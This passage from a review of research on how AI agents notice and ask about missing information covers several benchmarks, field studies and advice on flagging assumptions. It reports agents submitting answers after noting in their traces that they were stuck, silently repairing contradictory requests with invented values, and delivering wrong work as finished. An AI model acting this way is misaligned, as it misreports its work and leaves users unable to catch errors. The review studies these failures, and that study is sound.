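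*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found a similar gap between recognising ambiguity and acting on it in short factual questions. The study used 1,000 questions from an existing collection, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. Ten models were asked whether each question was ambiguous, and most recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the same models had to answer the questions, they typically gave a direct answer more than 95% of the time. Even the Claude models, which sought clarification most often, did so on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer.

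The recognition rates probably overstate how well the models recognized ambiguity. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so part of their success came from a tendency to say "ambiguous" whenever asked. The experiment used older models, such as GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5, and its prompt told them to answer. The traces in Ambig-DS are better evidence of the same pattern, because Gemini 3 Flash identified the gap without being asked whether there was one.

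### Gaps that appear during the work

In Ambig-DS, an agent can find the gap by reading the instructions and looking at the columns. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) places gaps where an agent would find them only after starting work. Its 300 tasks are split evenly between software engineering and writing database queries, and each contains three to five gaps. Some gaps involve terms like those that real organisations define in-house. One query task asks for "quick pit stops" without giving a time limit, and another refers to "overcrowded" schools although nothing in the database defines the term. Other gaps involve contradictions, such as a request for northern California that names schools in the south.

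Elfeki and colleagues kept a task only if models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking questions and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time when given all the answers. They also checked that models needed to explore to find the gaps. On the query tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 63% of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but 11% when it had just the task description.

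The agents could call a tool named ask_human. Behind it, a language model compared each question with the list of gaps and returned the stored answer if the question targeted one of them. Otherwise it replied "irrelevant question". The researchers measured recall, the share of gaps that the agent asked about, and precision, the share of its questions that targeted a gap. Their Ask-F1 score combines them:

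Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives a low score to an agent that asks about everything. If a task has five gaps and the agent finds four of them with 50 questions, its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8% and its score is 14.5%.

The table shows the percentage of tasks each model passed in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then with the ask_human tool.

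| Model and task type | All information | Could ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, queries | 87 | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro, queries | 86 | 17 | 23 | 38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, queries | 89 | 34 | 60 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, queries | 91 | 38 | 62 | 62 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 72 | 3 | 26 | 69 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro, software | 64 | 2 | 31 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 88 | 7 | 38 | 57 |
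| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69 | 12 | 36 | 28 |

Pass rates fall by more than the failure to ask would suggest, because an agent has to resolve every gap in a task to pass it. If an agent has a 62% chance of finding each gap, independently of the others, it will find all four gaps in a task about 15% of the time (0.62⁴), and will do so at least once in three attempts about 38% of the time. That matches Claude Opus 4.6's result on queries. The match may be partly luck, but the calculation shows that an agent can notice most of what is missing and still fail most tasks.

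Agents found fewer gaps in software tasks. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that models have learned so many common programming patterns that they fill a gap with the usual solution without detecting the gap. An undefined business term is easier to detect because models have no standard solution to apply.

They also used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed runs. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs and seldom detected that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 more often detected a problem but didn't resolve it. In 45% of its failures in one category, keeping to the task's requirements, it wrote in its trace that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

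### Newer models

Scores on this benchmark have risen sharply. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* in early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 ranked first with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3, compared with 9.7 for GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.0, compared with 38.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models in a family did not always score higher, since Claude Opus 4.8 scored 35.3, slightly below Claude Opus 4.6.

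The leaderboard does not label these scores, but they are probably pass rates, because most correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 300. They are not comparable with the figures from April, when Claude Opus 4.6 passed 24% of all the tasks, which suggests that Scale Labs has since changed its procedure. Comparisons within the current list are more reliable and show a large improvement.

A model could hardly pass three quarters of these tasks without asking about the gaps, unless it had seen the answers in training, which is possible because 200 of the tasks are public. But the pass rate doesn't count unnecessary questions, so a model that asked about every detail could do very well even though its user would find it tiresome.

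*NFTBench* (2026) tests recent models on a smaller scale, using tasks that involve NFTs, a kind of digital ownership token. In 13 of its 213 tasks, the correct response is to ask for clarification. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash each succeeded on 194 tasks overall, but Opus succeeded on 11 of the 13 clarification tasks and DeepSeek on only 6. On the artificially constructed clarification tasks, 10 of the 15 models tested succeeded at most 30% of the time. Thirteen tasks are too few to rank models precisely, but the results show that agents with the same overall success rate can differ in how often they ask when they should.

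### The effect of the harness

*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in products that developers use. With default settings, Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 7% of the tasks and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 passed 3%. Both products include a tool for asking questions, but the agents seldom used it, in some cases because the harness discouraged questions once the agent moved from planning to implementation.

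The researchers then added their own question tool and detailed guidance on asking. Codex did best when told that it must ask and would fail otherwise. This raised its pass rate to 53% and its average number of questions from 0.5 to 4.7. The same approach raised Claude Code's pass rate only to 12%. Claude Code responded better to a rule against inferring answers from the codebase, and its best pass rate was 15%.

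That rule would be poor advice in most real projects. By design, the files in HiL-Bench never contain the answer, so an agent loses nothing by giving up the search. In an ordinary project folder, an agent following the same rule would ask about codes that the data dictionary explains. The experiment does show that a low rate of asking can come from the harness as well as from the model.

### Gaps that an agent can fill

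An agent doesn't always need to ask about a missing fact. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed one or two pieces of information from tasks in three existing benchmarks, then ran agents on each altered task several times. They called a gap outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if the attempts ended differently and at least one succeeded, and benign if every attempt succeeded. In the benign cases, the agents had evidently filled the gap by inference or by exploring, for instance by listing the contents of a folder. The researchers discarded cases in which the edit had created a different valid task. Of the final 285 variants, 121 were outcome-critical, 94 were divergent and 70 were benign.

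This method is more realistic than having people judge the wording of a request, but it doesn't distinguish inferences from guesses. If every agent makes the same guess and it happens to be right, the gap counts as benign. The same behaviour would give a wrong result to a user with an unusual convention.

In the next table, "tool tasks" require the agent to combine various online tools, and "code tasks" require it to repair software. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the agent completed in at least one of three attempts, first without a tool for asking a simulated user questions, then with one.

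| Model | Tool tasks: runs with a question | Tool tasks: result | Code tasks: runs with a question | Code tasks: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42 → 74 | 81% | 69 → 91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39 → 71 | 11% | 79 → 79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46 → 72 | 12% | 69 → 73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44 → 65 | 0% | 73 → 72 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked far less often about code than about tool tasks. Part of that difference is reasonable, because only 31 of the 100 code variants had outcome-critical gaps, compared with 50 of the 100 tool variants. But GPT-5.2 gained 22 points by asking about code, so questions there could yield useful information. GPT-5.2 also asked the most questions, and on the tool tasks it gained less per question than any other model. Pu and colleagues call this over-clarifying, although it might be right for an agent whose mistakes are serious.

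How often the agents asked questions depended on what they knew about the user. In 300 runs on the tool tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when its instructions described a supervisor waiting to help and 124 when they described a busy executive. Its average progress through the tasks rose by 25.6 points with the supervisor and 16.7 with the executive. The number of questions also depended on the type of gap, ranging from an average of 0.99 per run for outcome-critical gaps with the supervisor to 0.22 for benign gaps with the executive.

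Pu and colleagues report that vague phrases such as "the file" or "an appropriate color" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the detail completely could make the gap easier to notice. Undocumented codes may cause trouble for the same reason, since region code 9 gives the agent a value it can use without knowing what it means.

### Constraints that nobody stated

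A user may also leave out a rule about how to do the work. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared missing rules with missing goals and missing context, such as the right data source. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version was complete, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context or a rule was either vague or missing. They ran each version three times on every combination of five models and four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and two versions of DeepSeek V4.

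| Version | Completed | Obeyed the constraints | Both | Estimated gain if requests had been answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Vague goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 6.6 points |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 24.1 points |
| Vague context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 6.6 points |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 9.6 points |
| Vague constraint | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 3.1 points |
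| Missing constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2 points |

Unclear goals mostly stopped the agents from finishing. Unclear constraints reduced completion by an average of only 2.1 percentage points, but they reduced compliance by 73.0 points. A user would therefore receive finished work and have little reason to suspect that the agent had broken a rule.

Huang and colleagues scored the agents against the original constraints even after removing those constraints from the task. An agent can't be expected to follow a rule it was never given, so the 4.7% compliance with missing constraints measures the effect of omitting a rule more than the agents' judgement. The results for vague constraints are a better measure of judgement because the agents had some warning. In one scheduling task, the instructions prohibited access to clearly secret material but described tools for reading user profiles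 as resources for the job. A cautious agent could have asked whether the prohibition covered the profiles.

The agents asked for clarification in about 14% of the incomplete runs, and nobody replied, so some of the tasks were left unfinished because an agent sensibly stopped and waited. To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of each run that contained a request with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task. This is generous, since it assumes one question would bring back all the missing information. Even so, the estimated gain for constraints was only about 3 points, because the agents rarely asked about them.

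How often agents asked for clarification depended more on the harness than on the model. With NullClaw, agents asked in 26.6% of runs on average, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three harnesses.

### Agents in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the largest set of observations from real use, covering about 500,000 interactive sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

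Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude is somewhat aware of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the figures. Complex tasks also give an agent more opportunities to ask, so even an agent that asked at random would probably ask more often on them.

When Claude stopped by itself, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), and 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how often it resolves ambiguity. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) reports a more extreme case from the archived Claude Code sessions of one programming project. The agent asked its user 35 structured questions, and 24 of them included an option to accept the current state of the work or stop.

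Users' interruptions give some indication of what the agents failed to ask. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). This category combines facts Claude could have asked for with ordinary mistakes, and it leaves out wrong assumptions that users didn't notice. Claude also classified the reasons itself.

Other field studies have the same limitation. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a language model read transcripts of real coding sessions and gave 87.5% of them a success rating of 50 or more. A rater that sees only the transcript cannot tell that a code meant something else in that company unless somebody mentions it.

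*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 coding sessions in which developers rarely specified a task fully at the start, instead refining it as they went. An incomplete first message may do these users little harm, because they look at early results and correct them. Someone who asks for a single report and reads only the finished version has fewer chances to make corrections.

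### Invented gaps and real ones

In both the laboratory and the field, agents adjusted how often they asked to suit the task, at least to some extent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked more often in LHAW when the missing fact was essential, and Claude Code asked more often on complex work. Both sets of results also suggest that the surrounding software matters, although only the experiments varied it with the model held constant. The field data provide little evidence about whether agents ask about the right things, because nobody recorded what they should have asked.

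Test designers know that each gap they plant exists, have checked that it matters and have stored a correct answer, but a real gap may lack these features. In a real dataset, an agent may face dozens of small uncertainties at once, and the user may not know what a code means or may misremember it. Real files also contain clues that test designers deliberately remove. Most planted gaps are in the request or the instructions, and all of LHAW's are in the prompt, whereas the meaning of a code is usually missing from the data or its documentation. The query tasks in HiL-Bench come closest to that situation.

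Above all, the best instruction for an agent depends on how common such gaps are, which these experiments can't show because the researchers chose the proportion themselves. On tasks with an unclear target, GPT-5.4 asked on 94% of ambiguous tasks and 65% of complete ones under the permissive instruction, compared with 33% and 4% under the conservative instruction. Both differences are 61 points, so the permissive instruction adds 61 questions per 100 tasks, whatever the mix of ambiguous and complete tasks. At the 5 minutes per question assumed in the previous section, those extra questions take 305 minutes.

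If a share *p* of the tasks is ambiguous, 61*p* of the extra questions go to tasks that need them. Suppose each of those questions gets a useful answer, a guess between two columns is wrong half the time, and an unnoticed error wastes 100 minutes. The extra questions then save 61*p* × 50, or 3,050*p*, minutes. The permissive instruction is better than the conservative one only if more than one task in ten is ambiguous. Anthropic's figures can't show whether the share is that high, because they count the questions Claude asked, not the tasks that needed one.

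## Asking questions that get a usable answer

The calculation above assumes that every necessary question gets a useful answer. Whether it does depends on how the agent words the question, when it asks, who receives it and what the agent does with the reply.

### What to put in the question

In the file of ten incomes, a weak question about the two entries of 99 would be "How should I handle the unusual values in the income column?" A strong one takes a few more lines:

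> Two of the ten entries in the income column are 99. Does 99 stand for "no answer", an income of exactly 99,000, an income of 99,000 or more, or something else? The data dictionary doesn't list the code, and no other column uses it. The mean income is 40,000 if 99 stands for "no answer", 51,800 if it is an exact income, and at least 51,800 if it is a lower limit. If nobody replies by noon, I'll leave both entries out and say so next to the result.

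A user might answer the weak question with "just remove the outliers". The agent would then drop both entries, which would be a mistake if they were real incomes, and the user would never learn that 99 might be a code. The user could answer the strong question in two words, and a colleague who knows the survey could answer it without opening the file.

| Part of the question | What can go wrong without it |
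|---|---|
| The item in doubt | The user answers about a different column or value |
| The readings still open | The reply doesn't choose between them |
| The evidence already checked | The user sends the agent back to a dictionary it has read |
| The result under each reading | The user can't tell whether the answer is worth looking up |
| The default if nobody replies | The work stops, or the agent picks a reading without telling anyone |

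The list of options should include "something else" because the agent may not have thought of the correct meaning. The default should be a step the user can reverse.

### Noticing, asking and using the answer

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured three steps separately: noticing that information is missing, getting it through questions, and using it. They had GPT-4o summarise 500 reports of real software problems, leaving out the details needed to solve them. GPT-4o also played the user, with access to the full report, and replied that it didn't have the information if a question went beyond the report.

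To test the first step, the researchers gave each model either a full report or a summary and recorded whether it asked anything. They tried three instructions that encouraged questions to different degrees. For the other two steps, they gave the models only summaries and required them to ask questions. The table shows each model's accuracy at noticing under its best instruction, where 50% is no better than chance. The last two columns show how often it solved the problem when it had asked which files to change and when it hadn't.

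| Model | Noticing | Questions per problem | Solved, didn't ask for files | Solved, asked for files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 4.0 | 43.8% | 46.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 84% | 3.8 | 37.9% | 59.5% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% | 4.6 | 4.6% | 13.2% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 63% | 3.5 | 24.8% | 36.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52% | 2.6 | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 6.0 | 47.6% | 40.2% |

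Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions unless it had to, but then it asked the most. It got about as much new information as Claude Sonnet 4, which asked a third fewer questions. The Sonnet models explored the code first, then asked about what they couldn't find. Qwen and Deepseek asked straight away, and the code would have answered some of their questions. Llama asked general questions such as "Are there any existing workarounds?" and learned little. Deepseek often asked for technical details that the person reporting the problem didn't have. These results support checking the evidence first, then asking about the exact item in doubt.

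Qwen also had trouble with the third step. After the user told it where the relevant files were, it searched for them again, and it solved fewer of these problems than the others. That comparison isn't controlled, because the models chose when to ask about files and may have done so on harder problems. But the repeated searches show that an agent can receive a correct answer and fail to use it.

Asking questions raised the success rate by up to 74% compared with working from the summary alone, but all six models still did significantly worse than with the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 61% of its full-report success rate, while Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80% of theirs. All of these models now have successors.

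### Repairs the user never agreed to

An agent can ask several sensible questions and still miss the one that matters. *SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 1,142 requests for scientific calculations and simulations. About half lacked necessary details and the rest contained contradictions. The models could ask a simulated user one question per turn and had to write a complete specification of the task within 11 turns. The main score counts a case as resolved only if the specification is correct and the model raised every planted problem with the user.

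GPT-5.2 did best on missing details, resolving 52.7% of cases across four scientific fields. The paper's abstract gives 52.7% as the best result for fluid mechanics, but the best score for that field in the detailed results is below 30%. The ranking was different for contradictions, with Gemini 2.5 Pro resolving 82.7% and GPT-5.2 56.0%.

The models also wrote correct specifications without mentioning the missing detail or contradiction in the request. Counting these silent repairs would raise the scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points for missing details and 14.7 for contradictions. On contradictory requests about partial differential equations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a correct specification in 31.5% of cases and never mentioned the contradiction.

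In one case, a simulated user asked for the steady (unchanging over time) temperature across a slab but supplied an equation for changing temperatures. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked for the slab's length and the temperature at each end. Each time, the user replied, "Make a reasonable assumption based on best practices." The model then dropped the time term from the equation and invented the three values. The result was coherent, but the user never learned that the request contradicted itself. If the user had wanted the changing temperatures and written "steady" by mistake, the model would have solved the wrong problem.

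In another case, the user's description and input file gave different element types, the building blocks of a simulated structure. Gemini handled this well by quoting both and asking which to use, and the user chose the one in the file. An agent can ask the same kind of question when a column doesn't match its data dictionary.

The size of the silent-repair gap is uncertain because another copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether a model had raised each problem, and its judgments matched a human expert's in only 71% of 80 cases.

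### Ambiguous data-preparation requests

The 306 tasks in *PrepBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) involve cleaning, reshaping and combining tables, which is closer to the kind of work where codes get misread. Nearly half of the ambiguities concern cases that the user's rules don't settle. For example, a user might ask for a $5 charge on fragile items and a $3 charge on orders of "$100+", without saying what to charge for a fragile item in a $150 order or whether an order of exactly $100 counts.

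The researchers tested ten models on the original requests, first without questions and then with a simulated user they could question. They also tested the models on rewritten requests with the ambiguities removed. The table gives results for six of the models. Gains are in percentage points over the original requests without questions.

| Model | Correct with questions | Gain from questions | Gain from rewritten request |
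|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 54.9% | 25 | 56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.3% | 28 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.0% | 28 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.8% | 28 | 49 |
| DevStral 2 | 33.3% | 20 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 16.7% | 4 | 27 |

GPT-5.1-Codex solved 85.3% of the tasks with rewritten requests, so by asking questions it recovered less than half of the performance it had lost to ambiguity. The 85.3% may be inflated, because the researchers had used the same model to check whether the rewritten requests were clear enough.

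Xu and colleagues conclude that the quality of questions matters more than the number. DevStral 2 used over 95% of its question allowance and gained 20 points, while GPT-5.1-Codex used about 60% and gained 25. But DevStral could have gained at most 31 points, less than GPT-5.1-Codex could have, so the comparison doesn't show that its extra questions were wasted. The problem is clearer with GPT-4o, which scored slightly higher than DevStral for finding the ambiguities but gained only 4 of a possible 27 points. This suggests that it made poor use of the answers.

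The models had the most trouble noticing when the user hadn't specified which columns should link two tables. They tended to assume their own choice matched the user's. They more easily noticed an undefined calculation such as "average price", which could be a simple or a weighted average. An agent that combines files should therefore check the linking columns even if the match looks obvious.

### Batching and timing

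An agent with three questions can send them together or one at a time. Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, score this difference on programming tasks with missing or vague requirements. Their measure, efficiency-adjusted recall, gives each missing detail a value that depends on the turn *t* in which the agent obtained it:

value = 1 / log₂(*t* + 1)

A detail scores 1 if the agent gets it in the first turn, 0.63 in the second, 0.5 in the third, and 0 if the agent never gets it. The final score is the average over all missing details. An agent that gets three details in its first turn scores 1, while one that gets a single detail in each of the first three turns scores 0.71.

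Among eleven coding agents, GPT5-Coder scored highest, at 0.72. It recovered 95% of the missing details, taking an average of 1.5 turns for each. Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen3-Coder both recovered 64%, but Qwen2.5-Coder needed 2.4 turns per detail and scored 0.37, while Qwen3-Coder needed 1.6 and scored 0.46. Li and colleagues found that GPT5-Coder tended to group its questions, while Qwen2.5-Coder often identified a second gap only after the user had answered the first question. One weakness of the score is that it counts turns rather than questions, so an agent could send twenty questions in its first message, seventeen of them unnecessary, without lowering its score.

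Batching questions saves the most time when users spend more time waiting than answering. If each question takes a user 2 minutes to answer and each message adds 3 minutes of delay, asking three questions separately takes 15 minutes, while asking them in one message takes 9. Questions that depend on an earlier answer should wait. For example, an agent has no reason to ask about the 99s in the income column until it knows that the column is up to date.

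*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly an answer loses its value. The researchers supplied the missing information after the agent had taken a set share of the steps it would normally need, rather than letting it ask. The table shows the chance of at least one success in three attempts on one of the three benchmarks, MCP-Atlas, in which agents combine online tools.

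| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Supplied at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal of the task | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input, such as the data source | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about goals must come very early, while information about inputs keeps its value until about halfway through a task. The figures support the claim about goals better than the one about inputs, because input information supplied 30% of the way through was only 0.03 better than none. The researchers also warn in the abstract that any type of clarification does more harm than good in the second half of a task. But in their software-repair tasks, supplying a missing constraint 90% of the way through still raised success from 0.56 to 0.68. The samples were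 small, with as few as five combinations of model and task for some types of information.

Not knowing what a code means is most like missing an input, so the agent should ask before the first calculation that uses the code. After searching the data and documents, it can send its remaining questions in one message, and ask again only if a later step reveals something new. In a separate test, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked much later. When they asked at all, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through the task, respectively.

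### When asking fails

The person who requests an analysis often doesn't know the codes. A sales manager may not know what region code 9 means, while the colleague who maintains the order form could answer at once. If the user can't answer, the agent should ask them to forward the question, which is easier when it contains everything a colleague needs.

Sometimes the user doesn't know the answer and tells the agent to use its judgement. That reply lets the agent choose an interpretation, but it isn't evidence that the interpretation is correct. The agent should still state its choice in what it delivers, as it would if nobody had replied.

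A user's confident answer can also be wrong, so the agent should check it against the data. If the user says 99 means "99,000 or more" but the column contains an income of 120,000, the answer can't be right for the whole column. The agent should then show the user the conflicting entry instead of repeating the question.

An agent can still fail a task after getting a correct answer. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) describes agents that didn't combine the user's reply with the original request, and so broke requirements the user had already given. Before continuing, an agent can restate the answer as a rule, such as "exclude 99 from income", and check that its code follows both that rule and the original instructions.

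Asking the user a question can itself disrupt the work. In *DRIFT-BENCH*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced faults into users' instructions and compared agents that could ask questions with agents that couldn't. On operating-system and database tasks with faulty details, asking raised the success rates of seven models by 11.5 to 23.6 points. On tasks that used outside online services, asking lowered success rates, by about 25 points when the request was ambiguously worded. After switching to conversation, some agents stopped following the strict format the services required, and others gave up over ordinary technical errors.

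### What simulated users can show

Nearly all of these results come from simulated users, which can show whether an agent asks about the right thing and applies the answer. They also rarely answer incorrectly. A manual check in *AppWorld-UL* found 4 wrong replies out of 312.

But people are harder to work with than simulated users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators were more cooperative, gave more information up front and showed less real uncertainty, which made the agents look more successful than they were with people. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

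The choice of simulator can also change the result. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that agents' success rates varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user. Compared with real users in four countries, simulators made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Somasekharan and colleagues' main score varied less, by under 4 points across three simulators. But all three simulators answered from the same complete specification, so the similar scores don't show that they behave like people.

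Bao and colleagues tested agents with simulated users who had different personalities. The agents succeeded in 57% of tasks with users who avoided giving details, compared with 67% for logical and precise ones. Even the evasive users had the correct information, but a real person asked about code 99 may have to remember a survey from three years ago or find out who designed it.

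## Stating an assumption so that the reader can overrule it

When an agent goes ahead without an answer, the wording of its report affects whether the reader can overrule its choice.

### Silent, named and overridable choices

Suppose an agent leaves the two entries of 99 out of the mean income. Its report could treat that choice in three ways:

| Treatment | Text in the report |
|---|---|
| Silent | The mean income is 40,000. |
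| Named | The mean income is 40,000, excluding two entries of 99. |
| Overridable | The mean income is 40,000. I took 99 to mean "no answer" and left out two entries. If they are real incomes, tell me and I'll include them. |

To a reader who doesn't know the survey, the named version looks like routine cleaning. The overridable version shows that there is another interpretation and that the reader can choose it. Agents seldom write this way. Stoisser and colleagues found overridable flags in at most 4% of any model's answers.

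A general invitation such as "Let me know if any of my assumptions are wrong" is no substitute for stating the assumptions, because the reader still has to work out what they were.

### What to put in a flag

A full flag for the income file might look like this:

> **The mean income is 40,000, based on eight of the ten entries.** I left out the two entries of 99 because I read them as "no answer". The data dictionary doesn't list 99, but surveys often use it that way, and the next-highest income is 62,000. If the two entries are exact incomes, the mean is 51,800. If they stand for "99,000 or more", it is at least that. You can include them by replying "99 is real" or setting `no_answer` to an empty list in the script.

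Like a good question, the flag includes the possible readings, the evidence checked and the effect on the result. The evidence also shows how confident the agent is in its reading. An agent may do the same calculation whether its evidence is that the data dictionary defines 99 as "no answer" or that surveys often use 99 that way, but someone else needs to check the reading only in the second case, where the evidence is weaker.

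The last part explains how to change the reading. A reader who has to request a new analysis and check it from the beginning may decide that a doubtful number is good enough.

The flag belongs next to the number it affects. A manager who copies the mean into a presentation probably won't copy a note from the last page, but may include "eight of ten entries" if it is on the same line as the mean.

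### The same assumption in code

If the income file arrives every month, a written flag covers only one report. The agent can also make the assumption a parameter of its program, a setting that a user can change without rewriting anything else:

```python
def mean_income(incomes, no_answer=(99,)):
    kept = [x for x in incomes if x not in no_answer]
    return sum(kept) / len(kept)

mean_income(incomes)                # 40.0
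mean_income(incomes, no_answer=())  # 51.8
```

A parameter makes the choice easy to reverse, but it can't detect that the choice has stopped making sense. For that, the agent can add an executable check, which stops the program if the data no longer fit the assumption:

```python
assert max(x for x in incomes if x != 99) < 90, \
    "Incomes near 99 found: check what 99 means"
```

If next month's file contains an income of 97, an income of 99 is more likely to be real, so the program stops instead of silently dropping the 99.

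*Beyond Reproducible Research*, by the statistician Roger Peng (2026), develops this idea into a way of writing whole analyses. Ordinary analysis code records what the analyst did but not what they expected to be true of the data. Peng therefore turns each statement about the data into a definition that the computer can test. For example, "this column has no missing values" becomes a column type called `vector_no_missing`, which the program creates only if no entry is NA (the usual missing-value marker in the language R) or −99. If the file loads, a reader knows that the column contains neither marker, even without seeing the data.

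Peng points out that fields disagree about what counts as a missing value, so writing down a definition is useful in itself. But the definition covers only the codes the analyst thought of, so the income file would pass Peng's check with both 99s still in it.

An analyst can also attach supporting checks to a result. In Peng's example, a mean of 4.6 comes with three checks: the column has no missing values, its median is within 0.5 of the mean, and every value is within three interquartile ranges of the median.

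Similar checks on the income file would give mixed results. Suppose the eight ordinary incomes are 22, 28, 33, 37, 41, 46, 51 and 62. With the two 99s included, the mean is 51.8 and the median is 43.5, so a check that requires the mean and median to be within 5 of each other would fail and alert the analyst. Without the 99s, the mean is 40 and the median is 39, so the check would pass. The outlier check would miss the 99s because the middle half of the ten values runs from 33 to 62, which puts the upper limit at 43.5 + 3 × 29, or 130.5. Peng suggests testing checks on simulated data with known faults to find out which faults they miss.

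Executable checks are also useful when an agent combines tables. Peng describes two three-row tables that should match by country and year, but one uses "US" and the other "USA". Depending on the command, the combined table has six rows, three rows with an empty column, or no rows, and none of these commands gives a warning. A check that the result has three complete rows catches all three errors.

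Peng acknowledges that this style is too long-winded for everyday analysis and doesn't claim it improves the analysis. A one-line check like the one above avoids most of the extra writing. But someone who reads only the report never sees the code, so they still need the assumption flagged in words.

### Source tags on engineering briefs

An agent that flags only its doubtful choices must be able to identify them. Yang and Wang (2026), in *From Topology-Optimization Brief to Solver-Checked Release*, tested whether an agent's own labels can identify such choices. In topology optimization, a program computes where to place a limited amount of material to make a part as stiff as possible. An engineer writes a brief describing the supports, loads and material, and the agent turns it into a specification for the program. If the agent misreads the brief, the program can still produce a finished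 design.

Yang and Wang wrote 50 briefs, of which 40 were complete, seven lacked a fact that would change the design, and three described impossible problems that the agent should refuse. The main tests used GPT-6.1-Sol. In some conditions it had tools to build the specification, check it and view a picture of it. In others it also had to tag each value with its source, such as "stated in the brief" or "assumed". When it could ask questions, a clarification oracle answered from the stored facts.

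| Condition | Right (of 50) | Wrong but delivered as finished | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 37 | 1 | – |
| Tools, no questions | 44 | 6 | – |
| Tools and source tags, no questions | 42 | 8 | – |
| Tools, free questions | 50 | 0 | 59 |
| Tools and source tags, questions only about items tagged as assumed | 47 | 3 | 6 |

Without tools, the agent mostly failed in obvious ways, by writing an invalid specification or refusing a brief it should have handled. The tools fixed many of those failures, but the agent also had instructions to assume missing facts and carry on, so it delivered more specifications that looked finished but were wrong. The tags probably had no effect on accuracy, since the agent also got 42 right in a second run without them.

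In the condition with tools and no questions, the agent's closing message mentioned an assumption in all 47 runs that delivered a specification. All six wrong specifications came with a list of the guessed values. But because the messages for correct specifications also mentioned assumptions, the presence of such a note didn't help the engineer decide which designs to check.

The source tags did slightly better. The agent marked an incorrect item as assumed in all eight wrong specifications, but it also marked something as assumed in 25 of the 39 right ones. An engineer who reviewed every specification with an item marked as assumed would have caught all eight errors by checking 33 of the 47. About one in four of those 33 were wrong, compared with one in six overall. These figures exclude tags on materials. With those included, the agent marked something as assumed in 38 of the 39 right specifications,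 partly because it marked a stiffness value as assumed even though it had looked up the value for a named alloy.

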